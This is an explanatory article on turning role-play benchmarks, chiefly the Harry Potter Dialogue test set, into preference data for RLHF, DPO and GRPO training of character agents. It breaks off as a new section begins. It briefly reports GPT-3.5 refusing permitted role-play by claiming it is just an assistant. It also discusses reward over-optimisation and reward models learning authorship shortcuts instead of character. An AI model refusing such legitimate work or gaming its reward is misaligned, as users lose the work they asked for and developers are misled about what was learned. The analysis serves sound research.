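# Character dialogue test sets as a reward signal for training role-playing agents

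## How are role-playing agents trained from human preferences?

A role-playing agent is a language model set up to converse as a particular character. The character may be from a novel, from history, or made up by the user. People use these agents in video games, in tutoring and for company. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites a May 2025 report that Character.AI, a popular service, had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters.

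Developers often start with a general-purpose language model and train it further. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. RLHF needs many judged replies, and role-play benchmarks already contain some. The 2023 Harry Potter Dialogue paper suggested using its dataset's test set, which includes good replies alongside bad ones, for RLHF. Whether this could work depends on how the training uses the data.

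### Profiles and fidelity

*CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese benchmark, defines the agent's input as a character profile $P$ plus a dialogue context $C_n = [q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, q_n]$, where the $q$'s are the user's turns and the $r$'s are the character's. The agent has to produce a next reply, $r_n$, that fits the profile.

The profile is ordinary text, and some profiles are only a few lines long (age, city, hobbies). *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls agents built on such short profiles "persona-based" and keeps "character-based" for agents whose material extends to relationships, scenes and states of mind. For *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset drawn from well-known books, a language model wrote profiles covering background, experiences, looks, personality, core motivations, relationships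 and the character's arc. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of invented roles, uses a fixed seven-part form: name and short description, skills, speech style, personality, past experience, limits of ability and knowledge, and sample lines.

Character fidelity means how closely a reply matches what the character would say at that point. Tu and colleagues split it into knowledge and persona. For knowledge, they check whether the reply draws on what the character knows, gets it right, and avoids what the character could not know. For persona, they check whether the actions and wording fit the character. *CharacterGLM* (2023) defines fidelity more narrowly, as agreement with the attributes and behaviours in the character's profile. A reply can meet one definition but not the other, because a profile is always much shorter than the book it is based on.

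*CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about a character's knowledge. The profile places the character in seventeenth-century England, and the user asks whether the character is familiar with computers. A reply that starts "Of course, computers" is fluent and friendly, but it is wrong for a character from that period.

A faithful response also depends on the point in the story. A character in chapter three should not know what chapter ten reveals, and may still trust someone who later turns out to be a traitor. In the table that Chen and colleagues compiled, only three of the character-based datasets record when in the story a line occurs. Fidelity to a character can also conflict with helpfulness, the usual goal for an assistant. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent playing the user's enemy, which plays the role worse if it is more helpful.

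Most single replies reveal few of the traits a grader might want to assess. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the user remarks that the character must have sacrificed a lot, and the character answers that it was all worth it. This reply reveals one opinion but gives a grader no evidence of the character's memory or knowledge. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote questions that draw out one trait at a time.

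### From comparisons to a reward

Much later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The first step is supervised training on about 13,000 prompts, which produces a starting model that has learned to imitate replies people wrote. For a role-playing agent, the replies to imitate might come from the book the character appears in.

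Next, the starting model writes several replies to the same prompt, and labellers mark which they prefer. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and collected rankings on 33,000 prompts. In role-play, the prompt is a character profile plus the dialogue so far, and the labeller decides, for example, which of two replies sounds more like Snape. Each judgment gives a preference pair: a context $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$.

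A ranking of more than two replies can be split into pairs in several ways. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025), annotators ranked five in-character replies per turn. Pairing only neighbours in such a ranking gives four pairs, pairing the best and the worst with every other reply gives seven, and using every combination gives ten.

Nobody can label every reply a model might write, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a number. They often build it from the starting model by adding a layer that outputs a single score. It learns from the pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that links scores to the outcomes of comparisons:

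$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training lowers its average over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose Snape catches Harry out of bed at night, and the reward model scores a cold reply 1.2 and a warm one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the cold reply is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the labeller did prefer the cold reply, and $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if they preferred the warm one. In the second case, training changes the scores by more, and in favour of the warm reply.

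The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. A reply that scores 1.2 in one scene is therefore not necessarily better acted than a reply that scores 0.9 in another.

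The formula also records only which reply won, not by how much. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin et al., 2025) describes this as a weakness for role-play, where one pair may contain two decent replies while another contains a decent reply and one that ruins the character. The paper adds that the labels are noisy because judging a performance is partly a matter of taste.

### Training the policy

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule for choosing replies. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 of them at OpenAI, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the model. The aim, which Rafailov and colleagues write out in full, is to make this quantity as large as possible:

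$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average reward over the prompts and the policy's replies to them. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference.

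In practice, training subtracts the penalty $\beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each reply's reward. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and one reply scores 1.2, but its log-probability is 5 higher under the policy than under the starting model. Its reward after the penalty is $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$. A plainer reply that scores 0.9 and is equally likely under both models has no penalty, so it ends up with the higher reward.

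Why pay this price at all? The reward model learned from replies like those of the starting model, and there is no particular reason to trust its scores on text that looks very different. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the replies varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers. (In a character, a collapse of this sort might look like the same catchphrase in every turn.)

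The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much hangs on $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model found Snape's two replies equally likely, the best policy favours the cold one by $e^{2}$, or about 7 to 1, at $\beta = 0.4$, and by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000 to 1, at $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, the policy depends almost entirely on the reward model, including its mistakes. This creates a risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the replies have stopped getting better.

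Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward. It comes out as $s(y) = \beta\,(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with both probabilities taken for the reply $y$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences, the extra term cancels, and the loss for a pair becomes

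$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

At first the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Each update then pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected reply down, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate text during training, which also makes it the obvious method for anyone with a fixed file of good and bad replies.

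Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the sampling and the reward but saves money elsewhere. PPO needs a value network, typically as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which replaces that prediction with an average over several replies to the same prompt. The advantage of reply $i$, i.e. the strength and direction of the push it gets, is

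$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of all the replies to that prompt, and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. If five replies earn 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.63, so the advantages are 1.58, 0, 0, 0 and −1.58. If all five had earned a 3, every advantage would be 0 and the scores would provide no learning signal. The full objective, given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), also limits the size of each update, as PPO does, and subtracts a KL penalty. In mathematics the reward can come from checking the final answer, but dialogue has no answer key, so something has to judge the replies. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar group-based method, in which the policy generates five replies per prompt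 and another language model, Qwen3-30B, scores them. Five is probably low. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because it judges each reply only against the others in its group.

### Whose replies the model learns from

Data are on-policy when the replies come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as an older model, another company's model or a novelist. PPO and GRPO train on replies sampled from the current policy during training, while DPO can use either kind of data.

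A preference pair helps most when its rejected reply contains a mistake the model actually makes. If an agent makes every character too polite, a pair whose rejected reply gets the character's name wrong will do little to fix that.

Zhou and colleagues used nearly on-policy data. They fine-tuned a small role-playing model on the best-scoring replies in their training data, then had it write several new replies to each script. A judge model scored these, and the high- and low-scoring replies were paired for DPO. The data is on-policy only at the start of DPO, because the pairs stay the same while the model changes. Fang and colleagues instead took replies from six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Qwen2.5, across 16,388 training dialogues. A model trained on the resulting pairs learns mostly from other models' good and bad replies.

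Strictly, DPO should be trained on pairs of replies written by the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest a partial fix for people who want to reuse a public dataset but don't have the model that produced it. They first train the starting model to imitate the preferred replies, so that it more closely resembles the missing model. Ouyang and colleagues describe a more expensive fix, which is to collect new comparisons of replies from the current best policy, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. They did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

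The replies in a character test set are off-policy because they were collected before the agent existed. Training a reward model on the test set partly solves this, since the reward model can score any reply the agent writes. But the agent's training then depends on whether those scores are accurate for replies unlike those in the test set.

### What the labels look like

Character benchmarks label their data in quite different ways, and some of the labels convert into preference pairs more easily than others.

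The most direct form of preference data is a good and a bad reply to the same context. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, each item has two dialogues with the same profile ("You are Harry Potter", for instance) and the same history, and only the last message differs. The source of the bad reply affects what a model can learn from the pair. One of Fang and colleagues' methods is to swap the profile. If the character is Snape, they replace his profile with Hermione's, let a model continue the conversation with Harry, and use the result as the rejected reply. A model can learn from such a pair who is speaking, but it probably learns less about the difference between an adequate Snape and an excellent one.

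Graded scores are the second form. For CharacterEval, 12 annotators scored replies from different models on a five-point scale. The scores covered twelve qualities, from fluency to empathy, though each example was scored on only some of them. Scoring qualities separately is useful because a reply can be grammatical and still fail completely to stay in character. For example, Tu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to answer that it was just an AI assistant and could not role-play. CharacterBench has 11 dimensions, on scales of two to five points. The question about computers falls under "boundary consistency", which uses a three-point scale. Two annotators scored each reply, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Scores can easily be turned into pairs by matching a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one to the same prompt.

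CoSER has a single reference reply, which is what the character says in the book. It includes no bad reply and doesn't indicate how good a different reply would be. Wang and colleagues took the speech from the original text, but a language model inferred some of the accompanying thoughts and actions. In the benchmark's own test, a model plays all the characters in a scene, and a language model then looks for flaws, using the book's version as a reference. *ACTOR* (2026) includes a scene about a model of a dome in which an agent playing Tommaso addressed himself by name, and both characters then repeated almost the same description of a handshake. A judge can mark down such flaws, but to turn the book's lines into preference pairs, a person or model must write the rejected replies.

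RoleMRC builds its preference pairs from instructions. Lu and colleagues matched each role with questions inside and outside its competence. Jessica Thompson, a local business owner, gets one question about resilience and another about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. For the second, the right response is to refuse or attempt an answer in character. Other items add rules, such as a required emoji or a word limit. The preferred reply is in the role's voice, and the rejected one is the plain text from which GPT-4o produced it. These pairs are clean and easy to make, but they mostly contrast a reply that has a voice with one that doesn't. A reward model could do very well on them and still fail to pick the better of two replies when both have a voice but one voice is wrong for the role.

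| Dataset | Label | Characters | Material | Training and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharacterEval (Tu and colleagues) | Five-point scores | 77 | 1,785 dialogues | 6,811 and 4,564 examples |
| CharacterBench (Zhou and colleagues) | Scores on scales of two to five points | 3,956 | 22,859 scored replies | 19,609 and 3,250 replies |
| CoSER (Wang and colleagues) | The book's own dialogue | 17,966 | 29,798 conversations from 771 books | Last 10% of the plots in each book kept for testing |
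| RoleMRC (Lu and colleagues) | In-character reply against plain reply | 10,200 profiles | 24,000 single replies and 14,000 pairs | About 38,000 and 1,400 items |

### Training, validation and test sets

The last column of the table follows a standard machine learning convention. Developers use the training set to change the model and the validation set to make choices, such as when to stop, which $\beta$ to use or which version to keep. They use the test set to measure the finished model, and that measurement is reliable only if the test set played no part in the training or the choices. A model can lower its training loss by memorising, and a line memorised from a test scene looks the same as good acting. Choosing the best of twenty versions by their test scores also inflates the result, even if none of them trained on a test item.

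How data is split into training and test sets matters as much as splitting it at all. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both sets. Tu and colleagues split CharacterEval by example rather than by conversation, so one turn of a dialogue can be in the training set while a later turn of the same dialogue is in the test set. A high score on that test set might partly reflect familiarity with the scene.

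CoSER and CharacterBench both make it possible to test models on material absent from their training data. Wang and colleagues trained their models on 90% of CoSER's books and left the rest unseen. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) tests on 100 conversations from seen books and 100 from unseen ones. Half of CharacterBench's test set uses characters that don't appear in the training data. Ding and colleagues built their benchmark for reward models from the test and validation portions of all four datasets, and kept their own reward model's training data strictly separate.

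## What does a character test set offer as a reward signal?

Chen, Wang and colleagues introduced the Harry Potter Dialogue dataset in November 2022 in *What would Harry say?*, and the final version of the paper came out in December 2023 as *Large Language Models Meet Harry Potter*. They wanted an agent that answers as Harry would at a particular point in the seven books. In one sentence of the limitations section, they suggest using the test set for RLHF. They ran no such training, and as of December 2026 nobody else appears to have published any.

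Other papers use the dataset for different purposes. *Speaker Verification in Agent-Generated Conversations* (2024) uses its dialogue to test whether a model can tell if two sets of lines come from the same speaker. *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations* (2024) does use reinforcement learning, but the dataset supplies facts about the characters, and the agent learns to acquire such facts in conversation and is not rewarded for sounding like Harry. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) uses the original Harry Potter prompt as a benchmark, and *PHASE-Tree* (2026) uses the dialogue with its own split by book.

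Any estimate of how useful the test replies are as a reward is therefore based on how Chen and colleagues made them and on experiments with other data.

### How the test set was built

Four devoted Harry Potter fans did the annotation. For the training set, they extracted 1,042 conversations that involve Harry, each with one good reply taken from the book. They also recorded 13 attributes (age, belongings, spells and so on) for 113 characters, and 12 relations between each of them and Harry. Two of these relations score how well Harry knows the character, from 0 to 10, and how much he likes them, from −10 to 10. Between meeting Ron on the train to Hogwarts and the sixth book, Harry's familiarity with him rises from 2 to 8 and his affection from 1 to 7.

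These changing scores are unusual. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve earlier role-play benchmarks and credited only the Harry Potter dataset with testing how a character's behaviour changes over a story.

The test set needed a different method because language models are usually pre-trained on a lot of Harry Potter text, so a model asked for Harry's next line might reproduce it from memory. Chen and colleagues call this dialogue leakage. To avoid it, they looked for places where the book contains no reply, such as an unanswered question or a remark of one or two sentences that gets no response. They kept the ones that Harry could reasonably answer. The final version has 149 of these sessions.

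The precaution works against reciting, because there is no line to recite, but it does less to stop a model from using knowledge of the plot from pre-training. *ACTOR* goes further by hiding book titles and character names during both training and testing. The precaution also has a drawback for anyone who wants a reward, because J. K. Rowling never wrote Harry's reply to any of the test dialogues, so the labels record what a few fans think he would have said.

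ChatGPT and GPT-4 supplied the candidate replies. Three annotators chose the most reasonable ones, and a fourth merged their choices or rewrote a reply that wasn't comprehensive enough. Each session has one to three good replies and about nine bad ones.

The first version had 178 test sessions, and its candidates came from dialogue models that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned on the training set. The switch to ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably made the bad replies more useful for training, because the smaller models often made mistakes that almost any reader of the books would catch.

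### Harry and the snake

In one of the paper's examples, from the second chapter of the first book, Harry is at the zoo with his cousin Dudley and Dudley's friend Piers, and finds that he can talk to a snake. Later Piers says Harry was talking to it and asks him to confirm this. Harry doesn't reply in the book. According to the annotations, he has no belongings and no affiliation at this point, and his affection is −4 for Dudley and −3 for Piers.

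| Reply | Source | Assessment by Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know, you stop talking nonsense, please stop targeting me." | Expected reply | Keeps the secret |
| "I was just asking where it came from." | ChatGPT | Harry would be unlikely to admit this |
| "Sorry, Professor Snape, this is an accident." | Dialog-GPT | Harry has not yet been to Hogwarts |
| "Let us go to see Hagrid with my owl." | BOB, with relationship information | Harry doesn't know Hagrid and has no owl |

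A reward model needs only a rough timeline to reject the last two replies. ChatGPT's reply is harder to reject. It is fluent and accurate, since Harry did ask the snake where it came from. Chen and colleagues reject it because Harry is among people who bully him and would probably play the incident down to avoid trouble. A character reward should capture this kind of judgment.

A reader could also dispute the label by arguing that Harry, who knows nothing about magic yet, might blurt out the truth or say it sarcastically. The label contains only the verdict, so a reward model has to infer that the issue was secrecy and not, for example, the length of the reply or the word "just".

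In the first version of the paper, annotators also checked ChatGPT's replies to 50 test dialogues. They judged 49 fluent, 43 consistent with the scene, 40 consistent with Harry's attributes and only 31 consistent with his relations to the other speakers. Fluent but inconsistent replies like these are good rejected examples for training a reward model, since it can't reject them for bad grammar.

### From candidates to a reward

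The simplest way to turn the test set into preference pairs is to match each good reply with each bad one from the same session. One good and nine bad replies give nine pairs, and three good and nine bad give 27. A full ranking of ten replies would give 45, but the annotators didn't rank the bad replies against each other.

These pairs can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives Harry's denial a score of 0.9, ChatGPT's reply 1.3 and the apology to Snape −1.5. For the pair with ChatGPT's reply, the predicted probability that the denial wins is $\sigma(0.9 - 1.3) \approx 0.40$, and the loss is 0.91. For the pair with the apology, the probability is $\sigma(2.4) \approx 0.92$ and the loss is 0.09. The size of the correction is one minus the probability, so the correction from the first pair is about seven times as large as that from the second (0.60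 against 0.08). Once the model has learned the timeline, it learns very little from the obvious blunders, and most of the useful signal comes from whichever of the nine bad replies are nearly good.

There is an alternative that treats the ten candidates as one multiple-choice question. For a good reply $y^+$ and bad replies $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_9$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{9} e^{r(x,y^-_j)}}$$

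A reward model that gives all ten replies the same score has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. This version counts each situation once and doesn't require ranking the bad replies.

A trained reward model can score new replies for PPO or GRPO, and it can also be used for reranking. The agent writes several replies, for instance eight, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reranking doesn't change the agent, so at worst a faulty reward model picks the least suitable of the eight replies.

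Chen and colleagues tested something close to reranking by having BERT-FP, a retrieval model from 2021, choose among ten candidates for each test dialogue. It put the good reply first 25.9% of the time (guessing would give 10%) and in the top five 78.8% of the time (guessing would give 50%). These figures are mostly of historical interest now, but they show that the task wasn't trivial for a small model of that period, even though it only had to recognise a good reply, not write one.

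*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments on several tasks that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred replies and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected ones. If this holds for role-play, the test set is weighted toward the replies that matter less, with about nine rejected replies for every one to three good ones.

There is a second difficulty with DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so training can widen the gap without making the good reply more likely. Both probabilities may even fall, as long as the bad reply's falls faster. *ACTOR*, which pairs a character's real behaviour with an invented alternative, deals with this by adding an ordinary imitation loss on the real behaviour:

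$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the preferred text, and $\alpha$ was 1.0 for the Qwen models and 0.25 for Llama. In *ACTOR*, the text to imitate comes from novels. With the Harry Potter test set, the agent would learn to write lines like "please stop targeting me".

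Reinforcement learning can also work without the bad replies. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) uses a language model to compare each new reply with a fixed reference. This judge is instructed to assume that the reference matches the character 100% and to give the new reply a percentage on that basis, which serves as the reward in GRPO. In the zoo scene, such a judge could give credit to a denial worded quite differently from the reference. But it would probably give a lower score to a Harry who changes the subject, which might be just as much in character.

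This route doesn't need the test set, because each of the 1,042 training sessions already has a reference from the book. The training sessions could supply preference pairs too, if someone generated the rejected replies. The same 2025 paper does this for DPO by telling a model that the user's persona and the agent's character are both unknown, then using the model's reply as the rejected one. So the test set is special because people chose between several plausible replies to the same question.

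### 1,341 pairs from 149 situations

If every session had exactly one good reply and nine bad ones, the test set would yield $149 \times 9 = 1{,}341$ pairs. That count overstates how much there is to learn, because the nine pairs from the zoo session share the same scene, question and good reply. If the annotators misjudged Harry in that scene, all nine pairs may be wrong.

OpenAI had a version of this problem with InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine replies per prompt, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, averaging the loss over those pairs also stops prompts with many replies from dominating. On the Harry Potter data, the same averaging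 would give a session with 27 pairs no more weight than a session with nine.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much the overlap matters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of pairs from the same session, 1,341 pairs are worth about as much as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1341}{1 + 8\rho}$$

independent ones. With no correlation that is the full 1,341. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 268, and with perfect correlation it is 149. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for this dataset, but it is unlikely to be close to zero, since every pair in a session depends on the same good reply.

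The same issue affects any attempt to measure how good a reward model is. Suppose a model trained on other data picks the good reply 70% of the time, and the evaluation uses one pair per session. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{149}} \approx 0.074$$

or about 7 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 77%. Treating all 1,341 pairs as independent would shrink the margin to about 2.5 points, but that precision would be false.

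Accuracy is even harder to measure when a developer trains the reward model on the test set, because some sessions must be held back to check the result. With 30 sessions held back, the margin of error at 70% accuracy grows to about 16 points. A reward model that had learned a fair amount about Harry would be hard to tell apart from one that was close to guessing. Testing on other characters would avoid the shortage, but it would not measure what the reward model had learned about Harry.

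Other role-play projects have used far more data than these 149 situations. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes two reward models, one for consistency with the character's background and one for how engaging the character is. Their seed data alone were 4,873 and 4,600 preference pairs labelled by experts. Fang and colleagues' dialogues, about 16,000 in all, cover 1,108 roles, according to *CPO* (2025). Song and colleagues built 14,671 pairs for DPO from 55 characters in 12 novels, and *ACTOR*'s training set has 270,856 records of what 3,939 characters did. Language models generated much of the material in these larger sets, so a single record may be worth less than a choice made by three fans, but 149 situations are still very few for learning what a person is like.

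### What the labels leave out

The most obvious limit is that all the good replies are Harry's. Chen and colleagues recorded attributes for other characters, but they annotated relations only with respect to Harry, because covering every pair of more than 100 characters would have been too expensive. The test set therefore has no case where the right reply is cruel because the speaker is Snape. The simple rule "sound like Harry" fits all the data as well as the general rule "match the profile", so training a reward model on the test set gives it no push toward the general rule. This is an inference from the dataset's make-up, but it is very likely correct.

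The profile may not help much anyway. In an example from the fifth book, where Cho Chang tells Harry she likes him, the fields for Harry's hobbies and character are both "None". His invisibility cloak is listed as a "stealth jacket" and his ability to speak to snakes as "Snake cavity", which look like translation errors, since the dataset exists in both Chinese and English. A reward model using the profile in this scene would have little information beyond Harry's age, his possessions and the relationship scores.

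Even for one character, the target response can change over the course of the story. Song and colleagues describe a situation in which a former bully gets in touch ten years later and asks Harry for help. In their reference answers, the Harry of the early books refuses, the Harry of the middle books hesitates and the later Harry agrees. The Harry Potter annotations contain the information needed to tell these stages apart, but the 149 sessions across seven books average about 21 per book, which leaves few examples of any one stage.

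The test set also labels each candidate as simply good or bad, so an apology to a teacher Harry has never met counts the same as ChatGPT's nearly acceptable answer. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2020), including two members of the Harry Potter team, had already argued in *The World is Not Binary* that sorting replies into relevant and irrelevant ignores how much they vary in quality, and that having people grade them can be prohibitively expensive. They used retrieval and generation models to produce replies of intermediate quality automatically, then trained on the resulting levels. A similar method might work here, for example by treating a much weaker model's replies as a third, lowest grade.

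A more serious fault is that some of the "bad" replies may be perfectly good. In the first version's procedure, the annotators picked the most reasonable replies, and all the others became negatives by default. Nobody had to decide that a reply was actually out of character. The scene with Cho shows how this could go wrong. The annotated answer has Harry stammering that he likes her too, with his face growing hot. GPT-3's answer was "I — I like you too." Chen and colleagues call it disappointingly concise, but it is hard to see what is out of character about a fifteen-year-old boy who can't manage a longer sentence. (GPT-3's reply appears in the paper as a model's output and isn't necessarily one of the test set's bad candidates.)

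This could lower scores considerably. Suppose that one in five of the bad replies is really as good as the labelled good one. A perfect judge of character would have to guess on those pairs, so it would get at most $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$ of pairs right. If it had to pick one reply out of ten, it would choose the labelled one only about 45% of the time, because there would often be several equally good answers. The one-in-five figure is invented, and nobody has published a recount of the bad replies. Still, this makes BERT-FP's 25.9% look less poor. A reward model that scored near 100% would have learned something other than Harry's character, so a developer shouldn't expect a good one to score that high.

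Mislabelled pairs harm training more than easy ones do. When the reply labelled bad is as good as the one labelled good, the pair still produces a large loss, and the reward model learns whatever difference there is between the two replies, even if it has nothing to do with Harry.

Another concern is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the candidates in 2023, and an agent built today makes different mistakes. Human-written replies beat ChatGPT's in 76% of the comparisons that Chen and colleagues ran, so it made sense then to treat human writing as the target. If a current model already writes Harry better than the annotators did, training it on the same labels would move it towards their weaker writing. No one has repeated the comparison on this dataset with current models, so this is only a possibility. Having people who know the books judge new candidates from the current policy would settle the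 question.

### Who wrote the good replies?

When the fourth annotator has rewritten the good reply and language models wrote all the bad ones, a reward model can tell them apart by learning to recognise human writing instead of learning what Harry would say. This is probably easier, and it lowers the loss just as well.

A reward model could score well on this test without learning anything about Harry. Suppose people wrote the good reply in 60% of the sessions, and the model learned only to recognise human writing, but did so perfectly. It would get those sessions right and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$. An agent trained on this reward would learn to write like an annotator, even though the accuracy would look good to a developer.

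The replies printed in the paper contain some fairly obvious clues that distinguish the dataset's replies from the models' replies. Besides "please stop targeting me", Harry's example reply to Uncle Vernon includes the phrase "I will obediently obedient", while ChatGPT's English is much smoother. A reward model trained on the English text could learn to favor slightly broken grammar, which would be wrong for an agent playing Harry, a native English speaker. The annotated reply to Cho also includes narration ("I said, feeling my face grow hot"), while the models' replies in the same example contain only speech. These are only a few examples, and the Chinese text may not have the grammatical problem. Nobody has tested whether a reward model learns such clues from this dataset.

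Research on safety training provides evidence that the risk is real. *More is Less* (2025) studied preference data for training models to refuse harmful requests. In one set-up, GPT-4o wrote the preferred replies and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. A simple linear classifier could separate the two groups by a wide margin. The paper concludes that the trained model seemed to be learning superficial features of style instead of a deeper understanding of safety. The problem could be worse in role-play, where style is part of what the reward is supposed to measure, so a reward model can't just ignore it.

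Mixing authors can still work. *DCRM* (2025) notes that some methods have succeeded with preferred replies from an existing dataset and rejected replies from the model in training, while other researchers report poor results with this kind of data. Using a single author also has a drawback. In *More is Less*, when the same model wrote both replies and a reward model ranked them, the preferred and rejected replies overlapped so much that they may have differed too little in safety for a model to learn from them.

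A developer could check the Harry Potter data for this shortcut with fairly little effort. One check is to train a reward model on the replies alone, without the profile, scene or dialogue. Nobody can tell whether "Yes" is in character without seeing the question, so accuracy well above 50% would mean that the replies contain clues to which one is labelled correct. Another check is to report accuracy separately for sessions in which the annotators accepted a model's reply unchanged. The reward model can't identify the correct reply by its human authorship in those sessions, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that it relies on authorship in the others.

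Another option is to remove the clue before training. The annotators could rewrite some of the bad replies too, keeping the mistake but putting it in their own words. *ACTOR* similarly revises its invented alternatives to match the length and form of the real behaviour, then picks the one closest in length as the rejected alternative. This reduces the difference in authorship but doesn't eliminate it, because the real behaviour still comes from a novel and the alternative from a language model.

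Song and colleagues avoid most of the problem by having a language model write both the preferred reply and the rejected one. The two replies share a character, scene and question, but fit different stages of the story. In one example, both replies keep Don Quixote's chivalrous manner, but in the one that fits his repentant phase he softens it and turns towards his family. A reward model can't separate these replies by authorship, or even by whether they sound like Don Quixote.

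They also checked whether style explained their results. Their trained 32-billion-parameter model wrote in the first person and the present tense, which the judges seemed to like, while the untrained Qwen3-32B tended to narrate in the third person. So they told the untrained model to write in the same style as the trained one and scored 150 of its new answers. The gap should have closed if style was behind the trained model's lead, but the untrained model's score fell from 53.8 to 50.0, against 56.7 for the trained one.

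## Has training on fixed, labelled character data worked?

Role-playing agents trained on other fixed collections of labelled replies generally got better at telling good replies from bad ones. The effect on their conversations is less clear.

The closest early experiment, *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shea and Yu, 2023), appeared in October 2023, two months before the final version of the Harry Potter paper. It trained a chatbot on about 42,000 existing replies, each given a reward of +1 or −1. This method, offline reinforcement learning, takes less compute than PPO or GRPO because the chatbot generates no replies during training and no reward model is needed, but it also means that the chatbot's own replies are never scored.

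### Where the 42,000 rewards came from

The replies came from PersonaChat, a collection of 10,907 conversations between crowd workers. Each worker played a persona described in a few lines, such as "i work as a stand up comedian".

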